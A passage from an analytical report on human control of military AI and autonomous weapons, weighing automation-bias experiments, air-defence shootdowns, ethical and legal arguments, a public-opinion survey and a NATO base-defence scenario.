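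But f may fall too. A reviewer who accepts every output leaves accuracy at a. Control is then nominal, and the review takes time without changing any result. Automation bias can make review useless, but only wrong overrides can make the results less accurate than the machine's own.

The value of *a* can also change between the test range and the battlefield, where the enemy uses decoys, jams sensors and avoids behaving as the designers expected. Even figures from combat can be unreliable. Bode and Watts recount official claims that American Patriot missiles destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 percent. The official method had counted a success whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not the Scud was destroyed.

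Human review can protect against such surprises. Suppose software scored 95 percent in tests but might score only 80 percent in battle. The reviewer from the first example lowers accuracy by 2.25 points if the test figure holds and raises it by 6 points if it doesn't. On average, review improves accuracy if the chance of the lower figure is more than about 27 percent. This assumes that the reviewer does as well in battle as in tests, but the fog or deception that causes the software's errors may also mislead the reviewer.

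### Experiments on automation bias in military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

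People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow it, and greater familiarity less willing. But these rates include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a high rate is not necessarily bad. Participants also got only slightly more than half of the practice questions right, hardly better than guessing, so it was sensible for them to take advice from a system described as thoroughly tested.

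In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were under 26 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where careful inspection could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI, against 9 percent for the civilians. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

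This direct evidence from future officers is encouraging, and the gap is large. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the result but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The difference could also come from how West Point selects its students, or from the cadets taking the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar to everyone. The cadets were also rested and earning a little course credit, unlike officers ten hours into a shift.

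The study is less informative about f. It reports that both cadets and civilians failed to follow correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. But only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected nearly all of it. The figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it can't be used to estimate how often the cadets would override a machine that was right.

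*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much higher rates of deference in simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images, each for less than a second, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and the researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

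In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent after disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. They did this even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Accuracy across all trials fell by roughly half as much, because the robot agreed in about half of them and participants then almost always kept their answers.

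The task tested memory for briefly flashed symbols, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it does not resemble real targeting. Participants did not need military experience. The West Point results suggest that trained people who can see the evidence defer much less. But in many real cases the evidence is unclear and nobody learns the right answer in time, and Holbrook's participants deferred under those conditions.

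Such results do not justify removing the person. The robot's advice was worthless, so a system that always followed it would have been right about half the time. In the first experiment, people who listened to the robot did worse than they would have alone, but clearly better than the robot would have without them. Experiments on automation bias show that a human check can be weaker than it looks. To show that the check makes a machine less accurate, an experimenter would have to use a machine that is usually right and count how often people wrongly overrode it.

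Advice also changes people's moral judgements, whether it comes from a robot or a human. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 48 percent changed their answer, and the robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 93 percent of those who had changed their answer changed it again.

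This dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets cannot have become less accurate. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, and others may have sensed what was expected of them in the exercise. But if officers are there to supply moral judgement, it matters that the order in which software presents its recommendations could influence that judgement. A persuasive colleague could also influence it, so this is not specifically a case against AI.

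### Three airliners

Air defence provides the longest real record of people supervising automated weapons. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. These four cases can show what went wrong and whether a larger or smaller human role might have prevented it. Because Bode and Watts chose them from accidents, the cases cannot show how often crews prevented accidents or the usual values of c and f.

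On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis air defence system and was in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats. The airliner appeared on its radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire four minutes later. By then the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, although the system displayed it as climbing, and an officer who could have checked the altitude didn't do so. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier, which probably contributed to the confusion.

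The crew introduced the error here, since Aegis had the correct altitude. It is less clear whether the airliner would have survived if Aegis had operated without the crew. Bode and Watts cite the Pentagon's finding that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, whereas Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. On either account, another check of the altitude would have helped. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which had the same radar data but no Aegis, held fire because he thought the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft".

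In July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. A Buk battery normally has a command vehicle and a separate search radar, but this launcher was operating without them. Its crew probably saw little more than a target at 33,000 feet and may have taken it for a Ukrainian military transport. The degree of automation is unknown. A fully automatic launcher with the same poor information could have made the same mistake, and more people watching the same screen would have added little. The crew needed better information, from the command vehicle or a link to civilian air traffic control.

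The Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020 was expecting American cruise missiles. According to Iranian officials, the operator mistook the airliner for one and tried but failed to reach superiors for approval. The operator had about ten seconds to decide. All 176 people on board died. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misclassified it.

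If they are right, the machine's classification might have been better than the person's. But the Tor's automatic mode reportedly targets anything it does not recognise as friendly, so letting it make the whole decision might have killed the same passengers. A rule that the crew must hold fire if it cannot reach its superiors would have saved the passengers, but it would have left the crew defenceless if the missile had been real.

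### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot cases are the clearest example of people failing to correct a machine. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to the area. Its software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules allowed for many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they covered a wide range of flight paths.

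The battery next sent the signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training, and the crew fired. British investigators later listed the Patriot's identification procedures and the condition of the Tornado's own equipment among the contributing factors. They also noted that the battery was operating by itself.

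On 25 March a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot noticed and destroyed the battery. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Bode and Watts say little about how this happened, but describe two relevant problems. Patriots were reporting ballistic missiles that did not exist, and in automatic mode the system could open fire by itself once the crew had set it to "ready". Three people died in the Tornado and F-18 shootdowns, which were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the campaign.

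Removing the crew would not have saved the Tornado, since the software had already labelled it a missile. Another lieutenant looking at the same label would not have helped much either. The crew lacked independent information and did not know enough about the system's weaknesses to doubt the label. The US Army had known before the war that the classification was not fully reliable, but it treated this as a software problem that engineers would soon fix and did not warn the operators properly. After 1991 it had also become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced the crews' training and experience. This is an example of the fall in c, which the army caused through its own staffing decisions.

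Afterwards the army required Patriot crews to get permission from the Air Force's controlling authority before each engagement. This increased human involvement and brought in people who were presumably better placed to know where friendly aircraft were. But John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, judged that the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Requiring permission only for shots at aircraft and slower missiles might have kept most of the benefit, but that rule would still have depended on the software's classification, and the software had misclassified the Tornado.

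### What people add

The decision by the captain of the *Sides* illustrates what a reviewer can contribute. Nothing in the radar data proved that the contact was an airliner, but its behaviour did not fit an attack. Psychologists call something similar a "broken leg" case, after an example of Paul Meehl's. A formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore its prediction. In targeting, the equivalent might be an officer's knowledge that a wedding is taking place in the village that day.

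Such exceptions are uncommon, and people also see exceptions that aren't there. Campagner and colleagues therefore make the outcome depend on whether people identify more real exceptions than imaginary ones. Where the machine is better on average, an officer who overrides it on instinct will probably make decisions less accurate, while one who overrides it because of a fact it did not have may make them more accurate.

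People can also refuse to act on doubtful information. Participants in Holbrook's experiments were less willing to change their identification of a target from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they deferred to the robot at least somewhat less when that led towards killing. But restraint can also lead to deaths. A year before the *Vincennes* incident, the captain of another American ship, the *Stark*, watched an Iraqi jet for a long time and chose not to engage it. The jet fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The navy then loosened its rules for opening fire, and the *Vincennes* was operating under those looser rules.

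Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, argues for human judgement on the ground. His *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were following it and getting closer. Its snipers reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

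Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat, though, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer from context which it is. Ramos argues that AI only computes probabilities and that more data or computing power will not give it this kind of judgement.

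The firefight is an odd basis for that argument, because human judgement failed there. An autonomous weapon might have done no better with the same reports, which all supported the same conclusion. But nothing in the story shows that it would have done worse, and one incident cannot establish what machines will never be able to do. The street scene is more persuasive as a reason to doubt test results. A developer can measure how often software recognises a rifle, but will struggle to build a test that includes every innocent reason a child might crouch by a road.

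Ramos also concedes that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions between them. A person would then make the decision and software would check it, reversing the usual roles. The experiments give some support to this arrangement when people are the better judges, as they were in the bird and bowel-video experiments. But the same arithmetic applies to software as to a human reviewer. If it flagged too many of the platoon's correct reports, the Rangers would either hold their fire when they needed to shoot or start ignoring its warnings.

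## Whether control may be given up for better performance

A person who has to approve a machine's decisions can slow them down and, if the machine is the better judge, make them less accurate. Whether an armed force may remove that person for the sake of better results is partly a moral and legal question. The case for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human involvement in a military decision is valuable for what it brings about, such as fewer mistakes.
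2. In some tasks, more human involvement brings worse results, for civilians as well as for the force.
3. In those tasks, no other reason for human involvement outweighs the worse results.
4. So armed forces should reduce human involvement in those tasks.

If human involvement is valuable *only* for its results, the third premise adds little to the argument, because there are hardly any other reasons to weigh. Most opponents would accept only the weaker claim that good results are one source of its value among several, and the argument then depends almost entirely on the third premise.

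"Reducing involvement" is also ambiguous. A navy that stops asking an officer to approve each shot might have its officers spend more time deciding where the gun may fire. If a system performs poorly both with and without a person, the force can choose not to use it.

### Whether involvement matters only for its results

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic comes close to the stronger version of the first premise in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), which compares two ways of defending a base. In one, an operator picks out a single person who is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching the base. In the other, an autonomous system looks for anyone who meets the same four conditions. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two, except in how well they work. If having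 a person confirm each target makes the system safer, the force obviously ought to keep that person.

This argument is persuasive if the four conditions cover everything that matters. But a badly wounded soldier might crawl towards the base for help, still in uniform and with the launcher on his back. The law forbids attacking people who are out of the fight, and an operator might notice that this soldier is out of it. This objection concerns the quality of the information, so Davidovic could accept it and ask for a better description or a human check.

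The army lawyer DiNapoli argues that people should be involved in military decisions even if AI performs better, because someone on one side of a war has to recognise the humanity of those on the other. DiNapoli can easily imagine AI outperforming people at key parts of distinction and proportionality, since it can consider more factors and never gets tired.

In DiNapoli's example, an autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded city. The fighters turn into a quieter street, where some civilians are still nearby. A block ahead is a clearing with no civilians. The drone fires in the street and kills civilians along with the fighters. DiNapoli supposes that the strike is lawful, because the deaths were not excessive and the drone had already waited for the crowd to thin out, but a person might have waited until the fighters reached the clearing.

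The example shows that a lawful strike can still be a bad one, but it is a weak argument for human involvement. If the drone could have waited without losing the fighters, the strike may have violated the duty to take feasible precautions. A programmer could also set the drone to wait whenever an empty area lies ahead, and many people would have fired in the street. Someone should make that choice with the civilians in mind, but the example doesn't settle whether they must be watching at the time.

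### Whether more involvement can harm civilians

The second premise is easiest to defend when civilians depend on the machine for protection. Suppose automatic defences stop 95 of every 100 rockets fired at a town, but only 85 if an officer has to approve each shot. Requiring approval lets ten more rockets through, so the lower performance endangers civilians rather than just inconveniencing the military.

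Poor results may often come from a badly designed human role, such as one that allows too little time, but Davidovic warns that improving the role can also leave the operator without real control. Developers test such systems with operators and change the display or the training until operators make the "right" choice often enough. For example, testers might keep rejecting legitimate targets that stand beside something resembling a school bus. If the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, testers will accept the software's correct answers more often. But when there really is a school bus, the operator will no longer see the detail that would have revealed it. Davidovic fears that this pretend control distracts from other safeguards, including not using AI for some tasks.

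The same gap in testing weakens the case for removing the operator. If the trials included no real school buses, nobody knows how the software handles them, and its measured accuracy does not account for them.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue for caution because of this kind of uncertainty. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which hardly any person would do. So a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall may still make terrible ones in situations that a soldier would handle easily. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to act as a fail-safe in those situations.

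But a fail-safe can also cause deaths. Suppose that over a thousand strikes, mistakes kill ten civilians if an officer approves each strike and seven if nobody does. Three of those seven die in blunders that an officer would have caught. Requiring approval therefore saves three people but leads to the deaths of six others, perhaps because the delay lets targets move into busier streets. Whether the force keeps or drops the check, the families of those who die as a result could fairly complain. The force should look for a check that saves the three without causing the other six deaths, for instance by letting the officer stop a strike without making every strike wait for approval.

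Caution makes more sense when nobody knows these figures in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that by default a person should choose each target, with software at most suggesting candidates. Governments could agree on exceptions that depend on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. For a gun that shoots down only missiles and shells, a supervisor who can override it might be enough. Weapons that learn, loiter or work in swarms would generally need more human control because they are harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out weapons that find their own targets after launch, unless the limits on time and place were so tight that the user was in effect choosing the targets.

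The earlier version of Brimstone, a British missile, could only search for targets by itself. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

If a new system would really save three lives in every thousand strikes, a default that keeps it out of use will lose those lives until governments agree on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini want governments to agree by consensus, which could take years, judging by the UN talks. Their default is easiest to defend where a force cannot test a system realistically, or where thousands of copies would all make the same mistake.

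### Control without supervision

Wood (2026) argues that a force can keep meaningful control of a weapon that attacks unsupervised by limiting where and when it operates and what it looks for. For example, an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farm machinery is idle but enemy tanks are still operating. The user could also require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must not attack.

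If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the user still controlled it, much as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without knowing exactly who is inside. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out a decision its user has already made. Decision support software becomes "will-offloading" if people defer to it instead of judging for themselves. Wood therefore thinks decision support can be the greater moral hazard, even though a person formally makes every decision.

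This reverses the usual ranking, with some justification. Someone who plans an attack with an unsupervised weapon has to think beforehand about bystanders and the weapon's weaknesses, whereas an analyst may begin with the software's answer. But this difference depends more on how people work than on the type of machine. A careless commander can launch a weapon with its default settings, and a careful analyst can write down a judgement before looking at the software's. Wood accepts that design and training can make a large difference to decision support.

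Wood is less clear about what control requires. He sometimes says that users must be able to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do. Elsewhere he says that people control even unpredictable systems, and that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it criminally. If control is that easy to have, knowing that someone controlled a weapon does little to help us judge whether an attack is acceptable.

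The defence assumes that armed forces are trying to obey the law, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and is not meant as an argument for using unsupervised weapons. Within those limits, it weakens the claim that reducing human involvement means losing control. A force can attack without a person involved at that moment and still act on a person's judgement, provided that conditions stay close to what that person expected.

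### Reasons that might outweigh better results

Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that without enough human control there may be nobody to punish. Convicting someone of a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon massacres civilians because of a bizarre recognition error, the commander, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can all plead that nobody could have foreseen it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the state cannot replace a criminal trial, which publicly condemns the act.

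DiNapoli is more optimistic about tracing responsibility. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man between thirty and forty in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the area was full of such men, the commander or the intelligence staff chose a bad description. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers or testers may be responsible. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody told the commander, those who trained its operators may be at fault. DiNapoli adds that finding out which happened requires good records.

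Someone can be held responsible if they were careless. If everyone took reasonable care and the weapon failed anyway, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true of a bomb with a hidden defect. An approval step would not help if the operator could not have spotted the error. It would only make the operator a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not prevent. Responsibility is still a good reason to involve people who understand the system, partly because commanders who expect to answer for mistakes probably take more care. But it is hard to see how the chance to prosecute somebody could justify a step that a force knew would cause more deaths than it prevented.

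The argument from dignity covers everyone a weapon kills, including enemy soldiers whom it may be lawful to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that even in war a decision to kill must be compatible with acknowledging the target as a person. If a weapon selects the target, no one has decided that this individual should die, and Sparrow finds that profoundly disrespectful. The philosopher Susanne Burri answers that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. But the complaint is about the people who sent the machine, who are capable of disrespect.

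A harder problem for the argument is that soldiers already kill many people they never see. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider each soldier in it. If that is compatible with dignity, an autonomous weapon attacking the same trench may be too, and if it isn't, much ordinary warfare also violates dignity. The argument is stronger when a force singles someone out. Putting a named man on a kill list involves a judgement about him, and it matters whether anyone has considered the evidence. Spending 20 seconds confirming that he is male, as a source in Gaza described, would not be enough. The argument does not apply to a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, because it does not target people.

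The last reason is legal. DiNapoli quotes Peter Asaro, a campaigner and scholar, as arguing that the law of war "does not impose a specific calculation" but imposes a duty to consider deliberately the loss of life and property an action may cause. On this reading, a machine that always produced the same decisions as a good commander would not fulfil the duty, because no person would have considered those losses.

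A commander can consider some of this in advance, for example by ordering a weapon to attack a missile launcher only if it estimates that the strike would kill at most one civilian. But if the crew then fires its last missile and abandons the launcher, destroying the launcher gains little and even one death may be excessive. Someone has to be able to notice the change and act on it, or the order has to expire before such a change is likely. A force may not give up this duty to get better average results. The amount of human involvement the duty requires during an attack depends on how quickly the facts can change and how many civilians are nearby.

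### Three rules for resolving a conflict

Boardman and Butcher do not explain what to do when the human involvement needed for legal and moral reasons makes results worse. One possible rule is to weigh meaningful control against performance, so that a large enough gain in performance could justify any loss of control. Another is to set a legal and moral minimum for control and seek the best performance that meets it. A force could also redesign the system so that the required involvement no longer makes results worse.

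The 2019 paper does not choose among these. Its list of relevant factors includes acceptable risk and the benefit of using the system, which suggests weighing. But it also treats obeying the law as mandatory for armed forces, which implies at least a legal minimum. Its six dimensions point to things designers could improve, such as the operator's understanding. The paper fits best with a minimum for legal duties, but it does not specify what that minimum is or whether moral reasons also set one.

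Suppose a ship's gun stops 95 percent of missiles when it fires automatically and 85 percent when an officer must approve firing. If a hit kills 20 sailors on average, requiring approval leads to two more expected deaths per incoming missile. Suppose also that the ship is in a busy harbour, where automatic fire has a 1 in 100 chance, per missile, of hitting an airliner with 150 people on board, and that an officer would always prevent this. The expected loss on the airliner is 1.5 lives per missile, so automatic fire results in slightly fewer expected deaths overall. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is 3 lives, and requiring approval results in fewer. A navy is unlikely to know the probability well enough to tell which case it is in.

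A rule that sets a minimum level of control might require the captain to know what the gun can mistake for a missile, limit where and when it fires, and be able to switch it off. Automatic fire in open water could meet this standard, so the navy could have its 95 percent there. In the harbour, the captain could not use the automatic mode without limits that protected the airliner, even if fewer deaths would be expected that way. Engineers might provide those limits by stopping the gun from firing towards the airport's approach path, or by linking it to a radar on shore that detects missiles sooner. But a missile might still arrive along the approach path, and then the captain would need one of the other rules.

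The rules differ more for a list of human targets. Suppose software lists 1,000 people as enemy fighters, 80 of them wrongly, and hurried analysts remove 10 of the wrong names and 200 of the correct ones. A force that weighs these effects against each other might drop the review if it valued attacking the 200 fighters more than sparing the 10 people listed by mistake.

A minimum could forbid attacking anyone on the list until a person with enough time, evidence and authority to refuse has judged that the target is lawful and that the expected harm to others is not excessive. A force whose analysts can properly examine 50 names a day could then attack at most 50 people on the list a day. Performance would still matter in deciding, for example, which names to examine first. Redesign could help the analysts catch more of the 80 wrong names and reject fewer of the 920 right ones. For example,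 they could see the original evidence, record their own view before seeing the software's output, and use a source that the software lacked. These steps take time, so the force might have to hire more analysts or accept a shorter list.

DiNapoli points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that nominates targets, because such software is not itself a weapon. The directive therefore governed none of three systems the military tested at a 2020 demonstration: one that combined data from many sources, one that recognised threats and generated their coordinates, and one that matched targets with weapons. DiNapoli would require meaningful human control over all such systems, defined as a person's ability to understand and shape their outcomes. People could exercise this control while designing and testing, operating or overseeing a system, and less involvement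 at one stage would call for more at another.

That flexibility suits C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, because its engineers can decide beforehand what counts as a threat. It is riskier for a list of people, because testing cannot establish whether a particular man is a fighter. DiNapoli also argues that people can control machines that process far more data than they can, just as a conductor need not play every instrument. But unlike a conductor, who can hear a wrong note, an analyst who sees only a name and a score may have no way to notice an error.

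A force should try redesign first, whichever other rule it follows. When redesign is not enough, setting a minimum level of control fits the law better than weighing control against performance, because a good result elsewhere does not excuse an unlawful attack. A minimum may put a force at a disadvantage against an enemy who ignores it, but DiNapoli replies that this objection would count against any restraint in war. It is harder to decide where to set the minimum. Requiring direct control over every attack, which Wood calls a ban in disguise, would outlaw missile defences that few people object to, while requiring only a signature would permit almost anything.

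### Replacing control with command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that armed forces command advanced robots instead of controlling them. The idea comes from mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which commanders explain what a mission should achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which they think defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. Under "meaningful human command", the machine would act independently within the commander's intent, which they believe could resolve the tension between human control and machine autonomy.

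Their only worked example is fictional and involves no attack by the machine. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and instructs it to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the change only when the vehicle is already partway along the new route.

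Control and performance still conflict here, even though nobody would want the vehicle to wait beside the tree while the soldier's condition got worse. The commander wanted a say in long detours, the soldier needed surgery quickly, and the vehicle put the surgery first. This was right because the soldier's life was at stake and the commander would have agreed, and calling it "command" does not explain that.

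Suppose a drone has orders to attack a convoy on a particular road and to request approval before leaving that road. The convoy drives off the road into a village and the radio fails. The drone follows and attacks because its mission is to destroy the convoy. The commander can approve or regret the attack afterwards but cannot undo it.

Mission command among soldiers has protections against this. A lieutenant can understand why a limit exists, refuse an unlawful order, and face trial for a crime. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, although a commander can have confidence in one. They rate machines as able to follow a commander's intent and show bounded initiative, whereas an earlier assessment had answered "yes and no". But they rely heavily on a story they invented, which is not evidence that real machines will behave as well as the fictional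 one.

The proposal therefore mostly renames the conflict. It replaces a narrow idea of control that Boardman and Butcher did not hold, since their account already includes limits set in advance. Its practical contribution is to make commanders state which decisions a machine must refer back to them and, for weapons, which limits still apply when the radio fails. An earlier proposal by Devitt, which Hepworth and colleagues credit with introducing the term in 2023, comes closer to this. It uses "advance control directives", inspired by the instructions patients leave about future medical care, to define what an autonomous system may do in a range of scenarios.

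### Public support in nine countries

Roff and Moyes based their case for meaningful human control partly on the claim that most people find it unacceptable for machines to apply force without it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide some evidence on this. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7:

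| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

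In every country, average support was higher for the non-lethal uses than for the lethal ones, and lowest for the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Support for that system averaged 3.89 in the United Kingdom. Jungherr and colleagues call this the only average below the midpoint, but they give the midpoint as 3.5 when on this scale it is 4. The ranking of the six uses is therefore more reliable than any claim about which uses the public accepts overall.

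People who thought AI benefits society were much more supportive of military AI, and those more willing to use military force were somewhat more supportive. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses overall, but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal use.

The survey is evidence of unease about autonomous killing, but it does not test the argument for reducing human involvement. Respondents did not see how many people would die with and without a person in control, so they never had to choose between control and better results. The question about autonomous lethal systems also described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which could mean soldiers or empty vehicles. Someone who accepts automatic missile defence but rejects automatic attacks on people could not express both views in one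 answer.

Even a better survey would not settle the moral question, because a majority can approve of an unjust way of fighting, though governments do need public support for what their forces do. Opinions about military AI seem to depend heavily on what people think of AI in general, which has little bearing on whether a weapon should be allowed to kill someone. The survey also did not include Ukraine or any other country with fighting on its territory, so it left out many of the people most likely to live within range of these weapons.

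## Setting the level of human involvement for a particular system

Annex B.2 of NATO's HFM-322 report describes an invented scenario about defending a military base. Software monitors approaching vehicles and estimates the probability that each one is attacking. Above 70 percent, a weapon automatically fires at the vehicle. Between 5 and 70 percent, a human lookout must confirm the threat before the weapon fires.

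The scenario has three episodes. In one, the lookout takes too long to answer and the attack kills 20 people. In another, the defences stop an attacker. In the last, the software rates a vehicle at 61 percent, the lookout confirms the threat, and the weapon kills a civilian driver.

Moving the upper limit would not prevent both disasters. If the commander lowered it, the weapon would more often fire without asking the lookout. It might then stop the attack that the lookout missed, but it would also kill more drivers like the one in the last episode. Raising the limit would give the lookout more vehicles to judge and more chances to answer too late. The episodes are fiction, so they are not evidence of how often either disaster would happen.

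### What counting lives would recommend

Suppose that an attack kills 20 people if it gets through and that a mistaken shot kills one. If the probability of an attack is p, holding fire leads to 20p expected deaths and firing leads to 1 − p. (This leaves out the attacker, who would probably die either way.) Firing therefore leads to fewer deaths if

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

which is about 5 percent.

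A commander who cared only about the number of deaths, and had no time to consult anyone, would let the weapon fire at nearly all the vehicles that are referred to the lookout in the scenario. For the vehicle rated at 61 percent, holding fire leads to 12.2 expected deaths and firing leads to 0.39. By this reckoning, shooting the civilian driver was a good decision with a bad outcome.

The trade-off looks much worse near the lower limit. Out of 100 vehicles rated 5 percent likely to be attacking, five would be attacking. Shooting at all of them would kill 95 innocent drivers to save 100 people at the base.

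If there is time to ask, counting lives can favour keeping the lookout. Suppose the lookout is always right but answers too late in a share d of cases, and the weapon holds fire until it gets an answer. Asking then leads to 20pd expected deaths, because people die only when an attack coincides with a late answer. This is fewer than firing immediately would cause if p is below 1/(1 + 20d). If the lookout is late one time in ten, the base should ask about vehicles rated up to 33 percent and fire automatically above that. If the lookout is late one time in fifty, it should ask up to 71 percent, which is close to the scenario's upper limit. So even someone who counts only lives needs to know how often the lookout is late before choosing a threshold for automatic fire.

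### The presumption of civilian status

International humanitarian law does not let the base shoot people on these grounds. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A driver rated at 5 percent is almost certainly not taking part, so the base would be aiming at someone it believes to be a civilian.

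The rule of proportionality does not apply here, because it covers harm to bystanders in an attack on a lawful target, and this weapon is aimed at the innocent driver. The commander therefore cannot use the 100 people saved to justify the harm to the 95 drivers, and soldiers may have to accept some danger themselves rather than shift it onto people who are probably civilians.

The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect troops. On that reading, a base could sometimes fire without certainty. But a 5 percent chance that a driver is an attacker would still be far too low, and even at 70 percent, three in ten drivers would be innocent. Both the automatic mode and the part of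 the scenario involving the lookout are therefore open to legal challenge.

A lookout helps only by knowing or noticing something that the software did not take into account, such as children in the back seat. If the lookout sees only the number 61, confirming it adds no evidence, and 39 percent of such drivers are still innocent.

### What a rating of 61 percent means

The arithmetic so far depends on 61 out of every 100 vehicles rated at 61 percent really attacking. The true number may be far lower if attacks are much rarer at the gate than in the data used to build the software.

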